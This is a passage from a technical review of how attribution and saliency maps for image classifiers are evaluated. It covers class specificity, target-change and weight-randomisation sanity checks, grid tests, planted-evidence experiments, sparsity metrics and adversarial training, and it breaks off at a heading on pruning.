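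The count depends heavily on how many features a method tags. Suppose each class gets its own random set of tagged features, without any network. If each set contains one feature in 1,000, the probability that a given feature belongs to exactly one set is

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37

and about 55,000 features are class-exclusive. If each set contains one feature in 100, about 66 are. If each contains half the features, none are. The random map in the study had a count of zero because it tagged half of the features in every image, so the zero doesn't show how many class-exclusive features a method with fewer tags would get by chance.

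In the frequency maps, many class-exclusive features could lie at the border between the strong frequencies, which exceed the mean in nearly every image, and the weak ones, which almost never do. A frequency near this border might pass the threshold in one class and narrowly miss it in the other 999. It would then count in full as a class-exclusive feature, even if it had almost no effect on the network.

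The definition is also ambiguous. A mean of 1/1,000 identifies a single class only if every class has one tag per feature, and the study doesn't explain how the tags of a class's 50 images are combined into one. If the mean covers all 50,000 images, 1/1,000 corresponds to 50 tags, which could come from every image of one class or from one image in each of 50 classes.

Shuffling the class labels would show whether the count depends on the classes. The researchers would keep all the maps, assign the photographs to 1,000 random groups of 50, and count the features exclusive to one group. Only the amount by which the real count exceeds the shuffled count could be due to the classes. Tagging the same number of features for every method, such as the top 5%, would make the methods comparable.

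### Tests that come close to changing the target

None of the study's experiments computes maps for two target classes on the same image, so none measures class specificity in the sense used here, though three come fairly close.

In the first, Liu and colleagues collected high-scoring frequencies from CIFAR-10 images of one class and swapped them into images of other classes. For four of the ten classes, swapping 1% of the features changed the network's prediction to the class the features came from in almost 80% of cases. For the least successful class, the figure was about a fifth. The swapped frequencies clearly carry information about their class. But 1% of a CIFAR-10 image is about 31 features, and if these include the strongest low frequencies, the swap replaces much of the picture's colour and layout. Liu and colleagues don't report the effect of swapping the 31 strongest frequencies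 instead.

Another experiment used artificial data in which each class had its own signal, and the researchers added increasing amounts of noise. The highest-scoring feature matched the correct signal in over 90% of cases, even when the noise had a variance of 5 and the signal's values lay between −1.8 and 1.8. This is good evidence that the method can find a known signal. However, each sample contained the signal of only one class, so a class-agnostic method that always picked the strongest signal could also pass this test.

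The researchers also tried to correct misclassifications on ImageNet by removing the highest-scoring frequencies from the photographs, starting with one in 10,000 and stopping at one in 1,000. This corrected 25–28% of the mistakes, compared with 3% for random removal and 20–22% for removal by frequency alone. Removal by energy did about as well as Fast Fourier Correlation, and the difference was not significant.

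The main example is a photograph of a kite, the bird of prey, which ViT-B/32 misclassified as a bustard. Removing 15 features corrected the prediction. When turned back into a picture, these features resembled a yellow background, which is common in photographs of bustards, whereas kites usually appear against a blue sky. This explanation is plausible, but the strongest low frequencies of such a photograph would also be expected to produce an overall yellow tint. Removing the 15 strongest frequencies from the same image would show whether the attribution scores added anything.

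Class specificity would be easy to test directly. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the method would adjust the image once towards "dog" and once towards "cat". The term |F| is the same for both targets, so the two maps could be very similar even if the network's contributions were completely different. Subtracting one map from the other would cancel |F| and leave only the part that depends on the target.

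Checking that the scores had moved to the right evidence would be harder, because every wave extends over the whole photograph and none belongs to the dog or the cat alone. Researchers could solve this with artificial images. They could train a network to recognise each class by a particular pattern of stripes, then show it images containing two patterns at equal strength. A class-specific method should give the highest score to the frequency of the target class's pattern, whereas ranking by energy would give both patterns the same score for either target.

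## Tests in which the right class evidence is known

The simplest test of class specificity compares one image's maps for two target classes. Other tests use images in which researchers know where the evidence for each class is, so they can also check whether changing the target class moves the map to the evidence for that class.

### Changing the target on one image

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, compared each image's map for its correct class with its map for a randomly chosen class. They measured similarity with SSIM, a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical pictures. On 200 images, several methods that change the rules of backpropagation, including guided backpropagation, scored very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave almost indistinguishable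 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, ran a larger test on VGG-16. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. On average, gradient maps were much further apart than guided backpropagation maps. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

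However, the gradient maps were also much further apart when VGG-16 had random weights and so contained no information about any class. The gradient of an untrained network is mostly noise, and the noise differs between logits. A large change between targets is therefore evidence of class specificity only if it differs from the change in an untrained network.

The measure of similarity matters too, especially for concentrated maps. Suppose two maps of 49 cells have the same very bright cell, and the other 48 cells hold faint, unrelated noise. The Pearson correlation between the maps is close to 1 because the bright cell dominates it. The rank correlation averages about 0.06 because it compares only the cells' ranks, and noise sets 48 of the 49. A researcher who uses rank correlation could conclude that the map depends on the class, although nearly all of the score is in the same cell in both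 maps.

A randomly chosen class is also usually absent from the photograph, so there is no correct region for its map to highlight. Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked class-agnostic maps for so long because each image in the usual datasets contains only one class of object.

### Why guided backpropagation gives the same map for every class

Nie and colleagues explain the behaviour of guided backpropagation with a small untrained network. It has one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a layer of random weights that lead to the logits. Let y be one patch of the image, w_i a filter, and v_i the weight of that filter's response in the target logit. A filter is active if w_i · y is positive, and the gradient at the patch is

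Σ_i v_i w_i, over all active filters

The weights v_i are negative as often as positive, so the terms largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops every term with a negative v_i. The rest is a sum of filters that all resemble the patch to some degree, and with enough filters their differences average out. If all the weights are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of c, the average contribution of a filter is

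(c²/2π) × y/|y|

This is the patch, up to scale. Changing the target class changes the weights v_i but not the average, so the map is roughly a copy of the image for every class.

In an untrained network with 256 filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of a tabby cat, while the gradient produced noise. The small size of the filters matters because fewer of them are needed to reproduce a patch. A network whose units each took the whole image as input gave a worse picture with 70,000 units than the convolutional network did with 64 filters.

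Trained filters respond mainly to edges and other patterns, so the map of a trained network leaves out much of the background. Nie and colleagues argue that this filtering is the same for every class, because all units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 would give nearly the same map. Their evidence is that two randomly chosen units have very similar weight histograms. Similar histograms don't establish this, since shuffling a unit's weights would leave its histogram unchanged, just as shuffling a map leaves its kurtosis unchanged. A further experiment supports the conclusion better, because the maps looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers had trained or random weights.

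### Why some relevance rules lose the class

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the target logit and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Several versions use the z⁺ rule, which divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

r_j = Σ_i r_i × [w_ij h_j]⁺ / Σ_k [w_ik h_k]⁺

Here r_i is the relevance of unit i, h_j is the activation of input j, w_ij is the weight between them, and [·]⁺ replaces negative values with zero. Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries.

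Repeated mixing of this kind removes the difference between starting points. In one example, each layer has two units. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first unit below and 60% to the second. The map for "dog" starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and the map for "cat" starts with all its relevance on the second.

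| Layers passed | Target "dog" | Target "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

After five layers, the two maps are practically identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a long chain of such tables converges to a single direction. The target class can then change only the map's overall scale, which plotting software removes.

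To check this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues started from two random sets of relevance values at an upper layer and compared the resulting values near the input. For nearly all the modified rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference image, and a rule equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When the researchers removed this interaction, its maps converged too.

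This proof doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, which isn't a simple multiplication because it sets negative signals to zero as it propagates them backward. Guided backpropagation's maps are class-agnostic for the reason Nie and colleagues give.

Using a different rule for the last, fully connected layers helps only partly. In VGG-16, it let the upper layers brighten or darken whole regions of the map, but not change the fine detail within a region. A map can therefore be class-specific at a coarse scale but not at a fine one.

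### Randomising weights instead of changing the target

The parameter-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues is closely related to changing the target class. In a network's last layer, each logit is a weighted sum of the same features, so changing the target from "dog" to "cat" replaces the "dog" weights with the "cat" weights. Randomising the last layer replaces the "dog" weights with random ones. A method that ignores the last layer's weights will fail both tests.

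Sixt and colleagues later corrected one of the original results. They confirmed that a bug in the code for guided backpropagation had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. With their own code, the maps still didn't change when they randomised the last layer, so the method is still insensitive to the class.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test with eight methods. Every method that leaves the gradient unmodified was sensitive to randomisation, and the rank correlation with the original map fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls passing the test a necessary condition for any explanation method.

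*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) seems to contradict the case against guided backpropagation. It used images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained networks differed visibly from its maps for an untrained one.

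The results are compatible, because this experiment compared two networks, whereas a target-change test compares two logits of one network. A network trained only to classify digits can learn filters that suppress shapes, and guided backpropagation shows what the filters let through. A network trained to recognise both dogs and cats has filters that let both through, so the map marks both animals whichever one is the target. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly concludes that such maps represent the information the network uses and do not score the inputs.

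*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods, still gives guided backpropagation as the example of a modified rule that fails the sanity check. Most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks, but *Disentangling Visual Transformers* ran the randomisation test on HiT, a vision transformer designed to give a score for each patch. Randomising all its blocks changed the maps greatly. Randomising only the classification layer reduced the rank correlation more than the ordinary correlation, possibly because the faint patches changed more than the bright ones.

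### Grids of several photographs

A grid test joins several photographs of different classes into one image, so that the right region for each class is known. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, credit the version they use to *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021). The score for the class in cell i of the grid is

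L_i = (positive score inside cell i) / (positive score in the whole grid)

A map that is perfect by this measure scores 1 for each target.

Averaging over all the targets in a grid separates class specificity from concentration. A class-agnostic method gives the same map for all k targets. The shares of its attribution in the k cells add up to 1, so the average score is 1/k regardless of where the attribution falls or how concentrated it is.

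| Map on a grid of four photographs | Gini index | Scores for the four targets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bright pixel, the same for every target | almost 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Perfectly even, the same for every target | 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One bright pixel in the target's photograph | almost 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Even over the target's photograph | 0.75 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

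For maps between these extremes, suppose a fraction a of the score always lies on the target's photograph and the rest stays fixed. The average is then

L = a + (1 − a)/k

A score of 0.4 on a grid of four photographs therefore means that a fifth of the map follows the target. On a grid of nine, the same fifth gives a score of 0.29. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) reports lower scores on larger grids for CIFAR-10 and attributes them to the task being harder, but some of the difference is due to the chance level, which falls from 0.25 to 0.11.

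The argument holds only for the average over all targets. If a researcher tests only the top-left photograph, a method that always marks the top-left corner scores 1. The median isn't fixed at 1/k either. A class-agnostic map that divides its score 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 among the four photographs has a median of 0.1, so a median below 0.25 isn't evidence that a method points away from the target.

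High grid scores also require some concentration. If a share L of the map lies in a quarter of its cells, the Gini index is at least L − 0.25, so a score of 1 requires a Gini index of at least 0.75. When concentration and grid scores rise together across methods, part of the relationship may come from this limit.

### What the methods scored

Rao and colleagues built grids of four photographs, each of which the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They computed 2,000 maps per method for VGG19 and ResNet152. Nearly all gradient-based methods did poorly when applied to the pixels, with positive scores almost as likely to fall outside the target's photograph as inside it. Integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM when both explained only the last convolutional layer, and Grad-CAM did very poorly on early layers. Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from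 explaining a small part of the network.

In most of the networks, the gradient and guided backpropagation gave every position in the last layer the same value, because the next step averages over positions. A uniform map scores 0.25 for every target.

Blurring improved the maps of integrated gradients considerably. They scored higher on VGG19 than Grad-CAM at the last layer when the blur was 257 pixels wide and the grids were 448 by 448 pixels. Blurring helps because positive and negative scores cancel before the test counts the positive ones. Suppose half the pixels in the target's photograph score 3 and half score −2, while in each of the other three photographs half score 2 and half score −3. The target's photograph holds only a third of the positive score. Averaging over neighbouring pixels changes every score in the target's photograph to 0.5 and every score in the others to −0.5, so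 the target's photograph then holds all of the positive score.

The effect of blurring on concentration depends on how the researcher treats negative scores. In this example, blurring lowers the Gini index from 0.10 to 0 if the researcher takes absolute values and raises it from 0.54 to 0.75 if the researcher sets negative scores to zero. The grid score improves by the same amount in both cases.

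Layer-wise relevance propagation did well at every depth, which is surprising given the results of Sixt and colleagues. The version that Rao and colleagues mainly used applies the z⁺ rule only to the convolutional layers, so the final layers can still direct relevance to the right photograph. A grid test measures only how much of the score each photograph receives, so a map can pass even if its fine detail is the same for every class. The results also depended heavily on the settings, and versions that gave little or no extra weight to positive contributions localised poorly, particularly at the pixels.

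### When the wrong photograph is real evidence

A faithful map can get a low grid score. The network processes the whole grid, so if it uses the same features as evidence for two breeds of dog, the map should mark both dogs. Choosing photographs that the network classifies confidently makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because a photograph confidently assigned to one class can still contain evidence for another. Rao and colleagues found that in many apparent failures, the maps marked features that the network might have used.

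Grids also differ from the photographs the networks were trained on. Each object has an unusual context, and the borders between photographs create artificial edges. A method might therefore do better or worse on a grid than on an ordinary photograph of a dog and a cat.

To remove the uncertainty about shared evidence, Rao and colleagues used a test called DiFull, in which the network processes each photograph separately and has a separate classifier for each position. Pixels in one photograph then cannot affect the output for another. The researchers also put the same class in two opposite corners to detect methods that merely mark everything typical of the class.

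Grad-CAM marked both copies, although only one could have influenced the output. It uses one weight per channel for the whole grid, and a channel that responds to the class is active in both corners. Layer-CAM avoided this mistake because it keeps a separate weight for each position. Grad-CAM's maps were specific to the class but partly unfaithful.

Guided backpropagation scored almost perfectly in the same test, but this isn't evidence of class specificity. The test changes the network's connections along with the target, and because no gradient can flow to a disconnected photograph, the missing connections alone keep the attribution scores in the right one. Rao and colleagues describe the test as a coarse check that any faithful method should pass, and note that it can't be used to judge the attribution scores within the right photograph.

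They tested only convolutional networks and left vision transformers to later work.

### Evidence that researchers plant in the data

Another approach is to alter the training data so that the network has to rely on a known feature. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) used photographs of pairs of similar bird species. They assigned the two labels at random, so that the birds no longer predicted the label. Then they altered every image with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture. A network that still reached high accuracy must have relied on the alteration.

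Of 100 networks, 70 had an accuracy above 95%, so nearly all of their attribution score should lie in the region where the alteration could appear. The best of five methods was SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution across many combinations of features. It put 69% of the score in that region on average, while a random map would put 40% there because the region covered 40% of the image. No method was consistently close to 100%. As the networks became more accurate during training, the region's share of the score rose clearly and consistently only in SHAP's maps for watermarks.

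In this test, the right region is the same for both labels, because the presence of a watermark is evidence for one label and its absence is evidence for the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where an alteration could appear, whichever label the image has. The methods often detected the watermark better when it was present. A class-agnostic method could score well on this measure, and a target-change test could wrongly penalise a correct method for marking the same region for both labels. The experiment shows whether a method finds the evidence but doesn't test its class specificity.

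Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, planted evidence for only one of two classes by adding a ball to every photograph of a cat and to none of the photographs of dogs. In the biased networks, the share of the score on the cat fell from 0.7–0.9 to 0.2–0.5, and the share on the ball rose from at most 0.1 to 0.3–0.8. In the maps for dogs, most of the score stayed on the dog, as in the unbiased networks.

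A removal test gave different results. Schaaf and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring patches with random values and measured the average fall in the output. The table gives the results for EfficientNet, where replacing randomly chosen patches lowered the output by an average of 0.04.

| Method | Biased network, cats | Biased network, dogs | Unbiased network, cats | Unbiased network, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
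| Grad-CAM | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Score-CAM | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

In the biased network, removing the supposed evidence for "dog" had almost no effect. Schaaf and colleagues infer that the network relied almost entirely on the ball and that the dog's features were irrelevant, even though the maps looked convincing and scored well on location. If the network outputs "dog" whenever it detects no ball, a correct map for "dog" has no particular place to mark.

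But the unbiased network shows the same pattern with the classes reversed, and it couldn't have relied on a ball. A simpler explanation for part of both results may be that a two-class network must classify even a badly damaged image as a cat or a dog. If it tends to classify such images as dogs, removing patches can't lower the dog output much, whatever the network used in the intact photograph. The removal test alone therefore doesn't prove that the dog's features were irrelevant.

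In their second experiment, Schaaf and colleagues always placed apples in front of apple trees and showed four other fruits against varied backgrounds. In the biased EfficientNet, the share of the score on the apple fell by about 50 percentage points, as it should if the network relied on the background. The right evidence here covers most of the picture, so a correct map has to be spread out, and a map concentrated on the apple would be wrong even though it would look better.

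Removing the highest-scoring patches of these correct-looking maps also had less effect than removing random patches. The network could still recognise the rest of the tree. Tests that remove small patches thus favour networks with concentrated evidence, and a poor result for a spread-out map may reflect this bias more than a fault in the map.

### Naming the class from the map

People can also judge class specificity. A researcher takes photographs that contain two classes, shows people the map for one class (the target) and asks which class the map explains. Both classes should be the target equally often.

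The chance level is 50%, by the same reasoning as for grids. A class-agnostic method gives the same map for "dog" and for "cat". If 80% of people answer "dog" when they see this map, 80% are right when the target is the dog and 20% are right when it is the cat, which averages to 50%. The average stays the same however sharp the map is and whichever answer people prefer.

Such a test needs no outline of the right evidence, but it depends on what people recognise. Zhou and colleagues point out that agreement with human judgement makes a map plausible without showing that it is faithful. A faithful map from the network that relied on the ball would mark the ball for "cat", but people who had never seen the training data would have no reason to connect a ball with cats.

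## Comparisons of attribution methods

If concentrated maps are better explanations, the methods that produce them should also do well on other tests. Researchers can check this by scoring many methods with several metrics and comparing the rankings.

### The sparsest of four methods

In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) compared four methods related to the class activation map: Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM and their own NObSP-CAM. NObSP-CAM estimates how much each channel contributes to the target logit and is designed to avoid counting evidence twice when channels overlap. Eigen-CAM does not use the target class. All four produce maps on the same coarse grid, so differences in resolution can't explain the results.

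The main comparison covers four convolutional networks and three datasets: CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and DermaMNIST, a set of close-up photographs of skin lesions. For each combination of network and dataset, Caicedo and colleagues used 200 images for a deletion test and 20 to 50 to measure sparseness. The deletion test replaces the patches with the highest attribution with zeros in ten steps and adds up the fall in the target class's probability, so a higher score is better. Many other deletion tests add up the probability that remains, so a lower score is better. Eigen-CAM scored lowest of the four methods, which makes it the least faithful under this scoring but would make it the most faithful under the other.

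The averages in the table are for the nine combinations with published results for both measures.

| Method | Average sparseness | Average deletion score | Deletion score, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.447 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.445 | 0.603 | 0.610 |
| NObSP-CAM | 0.429 | 0.600 | 0.611 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.691 | 0.582 | 0.647 |

Eigen-CAM had the sparsest maps in all nine combinations and the lowest deletion score in 10 of the full 12. Caicedo and colleagues conclude that concentration alone doesn't show that a map marks the evidence for the class. The results support this, but not the stronger claim that concentration makes maps worse. Eigen-CAM had the highest deletion score for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The other three methods rank in the same order on average sparsity and average deletion score, so the negative relationship between the two comes entirely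 from Eigen-CAM.

It is unclear which measure of sparseness the table contains. The published formula is

S = 1 − Σ_i |a_i| / √(n Σ_i a_i²)

where n is the number of cells. This is the Hoyer measure multiplied by 1 − 1/√n. But Caicedo and colleagues computed the values with Quantus, whose sparseness metric is the Gini index. Eigen-CAM's lead is so large that it would probably come first on either measure.

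### Why Eigen-CAM's maps are concentrated and class-agnostic

Eigen-CAM applies principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the strongest pattern in a table of numbers, to the channels' activation maps. It looks for one weight v_k per channel and adds up the maps with these weights:

M_ij = Σ_k v_k A^k_ij

The weights maximize Σ_ij M_ij², subject to their squares summing to one. Some implementations first subtract each channel's average.

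Suppose an image of a dog and a cat has four positions and the layer has two channels. One channel responds to the dog, with values 6, 0, 0, 0, and the other to the cat, with values 0, 0, 0, 3. The squared values add up to 36 for the dog channel and 9 for the cat channel, so Eigen-CAM gives the dog channel all the weight. The map is 6, 0, 0, 0 whether the target is "dog" or "cat", because Eigen-CAM doesn't use the target class. Grad-CAM would give the cat channel a high weight for the target "cat".

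The same calculation tends to produce concentrated maps. Squaring gives the most active positions a large influence on the weights, so the map usually highlights whatever activates the network most, often the main object. Caicedo and colleagues attribute the sparseness to the method's focus on dominant directions, but these are directions among channels, and a dominant pattern can cover much of the image. For example, if the dog channel had values of 3, 3, 3, 0 at four positions and the cat channel had 0, 0, 0, 5, the sums of squares would be 27 and 25. The dog channel would dominate, and the map would be bright at three of the four positions.

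In a photograph with one main object, the strongest pattern is likely to lie on the target. This may be why Eigen-CAM's average deletion score is only 0.035 below Grad-CAM's, even though Eigen-CAM ignores the class. A photograph of a dog and a cat, with each animal as the target in turn, would be a much harder test. Caicedo and colleagues didn't run this test, so their deletion scores don't measure class specificity.

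### Rankings across many methods

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* presents a much larger benchmark, with 17 methods and 20 metrics of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. It covers ordinary images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as a set of points. The complexity metrics are the Gini index, entropy and effective complexity, which is the number of attributions above a threshold.

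The benchmark gives each method's average ranks for faithfulness and complexity, but not the correlation between them. The table shows rank correlations calculated from these averages. A positive value means that methods with more concentrated maps tended to be more faithful.

| Data | Convolutional and similar networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Images | −0.27 | −0.06 |
| Medical scans | 0.40 | 0.66 |
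| Point clouds | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The image results show little sign of a relationship between concentration and faithfulness. The value of −0.27 comes from 14 methods and weakens to −0.12 without Expected Gradients, which ranked first for faithfulness and tied for last on concentration. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the most concentrated image maps overall but ranked poorly for faithfulness. The benchmark paper suggests that it assigns scores to so few pixels that it misses important ones.

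The positive values for scans and point clouds are harder to explain. Grad-CAM and its relatives produce especially blocky maps for scans and rank poorly on both criteria, but excluding them only lowers the correlations for scans from 0.40 to 0.34 and from 0.66 to 0.56. The point-cloud tests didn't include them. Concentration may correlate with faithfulness for these data, but the evidence is weaker than the number of methods suggests. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and input times gradient received very similar rankings throughout, so they hardly count as three independent methods.

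The benchmark has no test that changes the target class. It also leaves out localisation, because such tests need annotated objects.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) did include a target-change test, Random Logit, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*. They applied 14 metrics to nine attribution methods and three comparison maps: random noise, an edge detector and a bright spot in the centre, much like READ's centre map. They used 2,000 ImageNet images with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one.

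They compared the metrics using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two metrics put every pair of maps in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order. The Gini index and entropy ranked the maps almost identically, with τ between 0.94 and 1.0. For 12 maps, 0.94 means that the two metrics ordered only two of the 66 pairs differently. Random Logit and the test that randomises a network's weights also agreed fairly well, with τ of 0.76 for both ImageNet networks and 0.53 for CIFAR-10.

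Stassin and colleagues found no correlation between metrics of different kinds that was significant for both ImageNet networks, so concentration didn't reliably predict either faithfulness or the response to a change of target. But with only 12 maps, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.43 to be significant. If the researchers corrected for all 91 pairs of metrics, the threshold would be about 0.76, and a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. Random Logit also measures only how much a map changes, not whether it moves to the right evidence.

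Other work compares metrics only within each criterion. In *DocXEval*, the rank correlations between complexity metrics were only 0.54 to 0.66, so which method is most concentrated can depend on the metric. Bhatt and colleagues left the interaction between different evaluation criteria to future work.

### The choice of faithfulness test

A correlation with faithfulness also depends on how the researcher measures faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) divides a faithfulness test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count as support for the explanation, and how to combine the results. It examines three versions of faithfulness and shows that any two of them can rank the same explanations differently.

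In the large benchmark, occlusion ranked 3rd of 17 methods when the faithfulness test altered whole regions of an image, but 12th, 15th and 16th in three tests that altered small groups of pixels. Occlusion covers square regions of an image and records the change in the output, so the region test works much like the method itself. The pixel tests penalise a method that gives every pixel in a region a similar score.

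Some faithfulness metrics were negatively correlated with each other across methods. Averaging several metrics can hide this disagreement, and adding more metrics of one kind would shift the average in favour of the methods that score well on them.

### How resolution alone can produce a correlation

Methods that assign scores pixel by pixel often produce maps with many zeros, which raises the Gini index. The maps' fine detail also helps them in tests that remove individual pixels. Stassin and colleagues observe that the sparser maps of gradient-based methods usually score best on such tests, and recommend comparing only methods that produce similar kinds of maps. Caicedo and colleagues found that all their coarse maps scored near zero on a pixel-level test, so they removed patches instead.

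The table uses invented values for six methods to show how this can mislead.

| Method | Gini index | Score when removing pixels | Score when removing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Coarse B | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Coarse C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Fine A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Fine B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Fine C | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Within both the group of three coarse methods and the group of three fine methods, the Gini index has zero correlation with the pixel-removal and patch-removal scores. Across all six methods, however, its correlation is 0.87 with the pixel-removal score and −0.87 with the patch-removal score. A researcher who pooled the methods could therefore report a strong relationship in either direction, depending on the test.

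Resolution can also affect comparisons between datasets. In the tests by Caicedo and colleagues, Grad-CAM's sparseness was 0.24 to 0.29 on CIFAR-10 and 0.40 to 0.62 on the other two datasets. For two of the three networks, the CIFAR-10 images were 128 pixels wide, which gives a final grid of about 4 by 4 cells, while images of 224 pixels give 7 by 7. One bright cell covers a larger share of the smaller grid, so part of the difference in sparseness may come from image size rather than from how the networks use evidence.

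### Whether concentrated maps are easier to use

*BEExAI* describes complexity metrics as measures of clarity and human interpretability, but they are calculated from the attribution scores alone. Only a test with people can show whether a concentrated map helps them understand a network better.

In the large benchmark, complexity metrics rated most Grad-CAM-type and attention-based maps as relatively complex, although these maps looked more localised and less noisy to the researchers. The metrics don't take pixel position into account, so they rate a few scattered pixels as less complex than a single smooth patch. The researchers recommend either developing new metrics or returning to careful user studies.

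A user study could take one method's maps, make them more or less concentrated, and ask people to predict how the network will classify an altered photograph. Comparing different methods is less informative. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked people to name the class that a map explained, the maps differed in both sharpness and class specificity, so better answers couldn't be attributed to sharpness alone. The proposed study should also record confidence, because a sharp map of the wrong object could make people more certain but no more accurate.

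### Methods differ in several ways at once

A comparison between methods can't isolate the effect of concentration, even when all the maps have the same resolution. Eigen-CAM differs from Grad-CAM both in how concentrated its maps are and in whether it uses the target class. Its lower deletion score could be due to the missing class information, to the way it combines channels, or to both.

Concentration alone can't explain the difference, because a deletion test uses only the order of the patches. Suppose four patches have scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Squaring the scores gives 16, 4, 1 and 1, which raises the Gini index from 0.31 to 0.55. The order stays the same, so the test removes the same patches at every step and gives the same result. Eigen-CAM's lower deletion score must therefore come from ranking the patches differently.

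## Experiments that change one property and watch the other

An experiment can isolate the effect of concentration better than a comparison of methods can. The researcher changes one thing, such as the finished map, the network's training or one setting of the method, and measures concentration and class specificity before and after.

### Squaring every score

The simplest change is to square every score in a finished map. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 become 16, 9, 4 and 1, which raises the Gini index from 0.25 to 0.42. Squaring keeps the cells in the same order, so it doesn't change the results of ranking-based removal tests or the rank correlation between the maps for two target classes.

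Measures that use the size of the scores do change. Suppose the map for "dog" gives 4 to the dog and 3 to the cat, and the map for "cat" does the reverse. In both maps, 57% of the score is on the right animal. Squaring raises this to 64% and lowers the overlap O between the maps from 0.86 to 0.72. A grid test, which scores a map by the share on the right photograph, would record an improvement, although squaring added no information about either animal. A class-agnostic method can't raise its grid score this way, because its average over all targets stays at chance. For other methods, a rank-based comparison alongside the grid score would show whether anything besides the contrast had changed.

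### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a small change to every training example, chosen to raise the network's error as much as possible, so that the network learns to classify altered inputs. Chalasani and colleagues worked out why adversarial training should make attribution maps more concentrated for a model with a single layer of weights.

Let x_i be the features, w_i their weights, and y the label, either 1 or −1. The ordinary loss is g(−y Σ_i w_i x_i), where g is an increasing function. If the adversary can change each feature by up to ε, the worst change turns the loss into

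g(ε Σ_i |w_i| − y Σ_i w_i x_i)

One training step then changes w_i in proportion to

y x_i − ε sgn(w_i)

where sgn(w_i) is the sign of the weight. The average of y x_i measures how strongly the feature goes with the label. Suppose this is 0.05 for a feature with a positive weight. Ordinary training tends to increase the weight, but with ε = 0.1 the second term is larger and the weight tends to shrink. A feature with a strength of 0.5 would hardly suffer. Weak features therefore lose their weights, and integrated gradients gives them scores near zero. The theorem describes the average effect of a single training step on a group of features, so it doesn't guarantee that the finished model has few large weights.

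In experiments, adversarial training raised the Gini index of the maps with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images, including in convolutional networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, where the theory doesn't apply. Chalasani and colleagues compared adversarial training with a standard penalty on the sum of absolute weights. The penalty concentrated the maps almost as well in one-layer models, but did much worse in the convolutional networks at similar accuracy. Concentrated maps in a deep network therefore don't seem to require many weights near zero.

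Chalasani and colleagues studied the concentration and stability of maps, neither of which involves a second target class. For two of their datasets, though, the effect on class specificity follows from the mathematics. They trained logistic regression models on two-class tasks, recognising spam and classifying mushrooms. With two classes, the probability maps differ only in sign, so the difference between their absolute values stayed at zero as the maps became more concentrated.

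### Pruning

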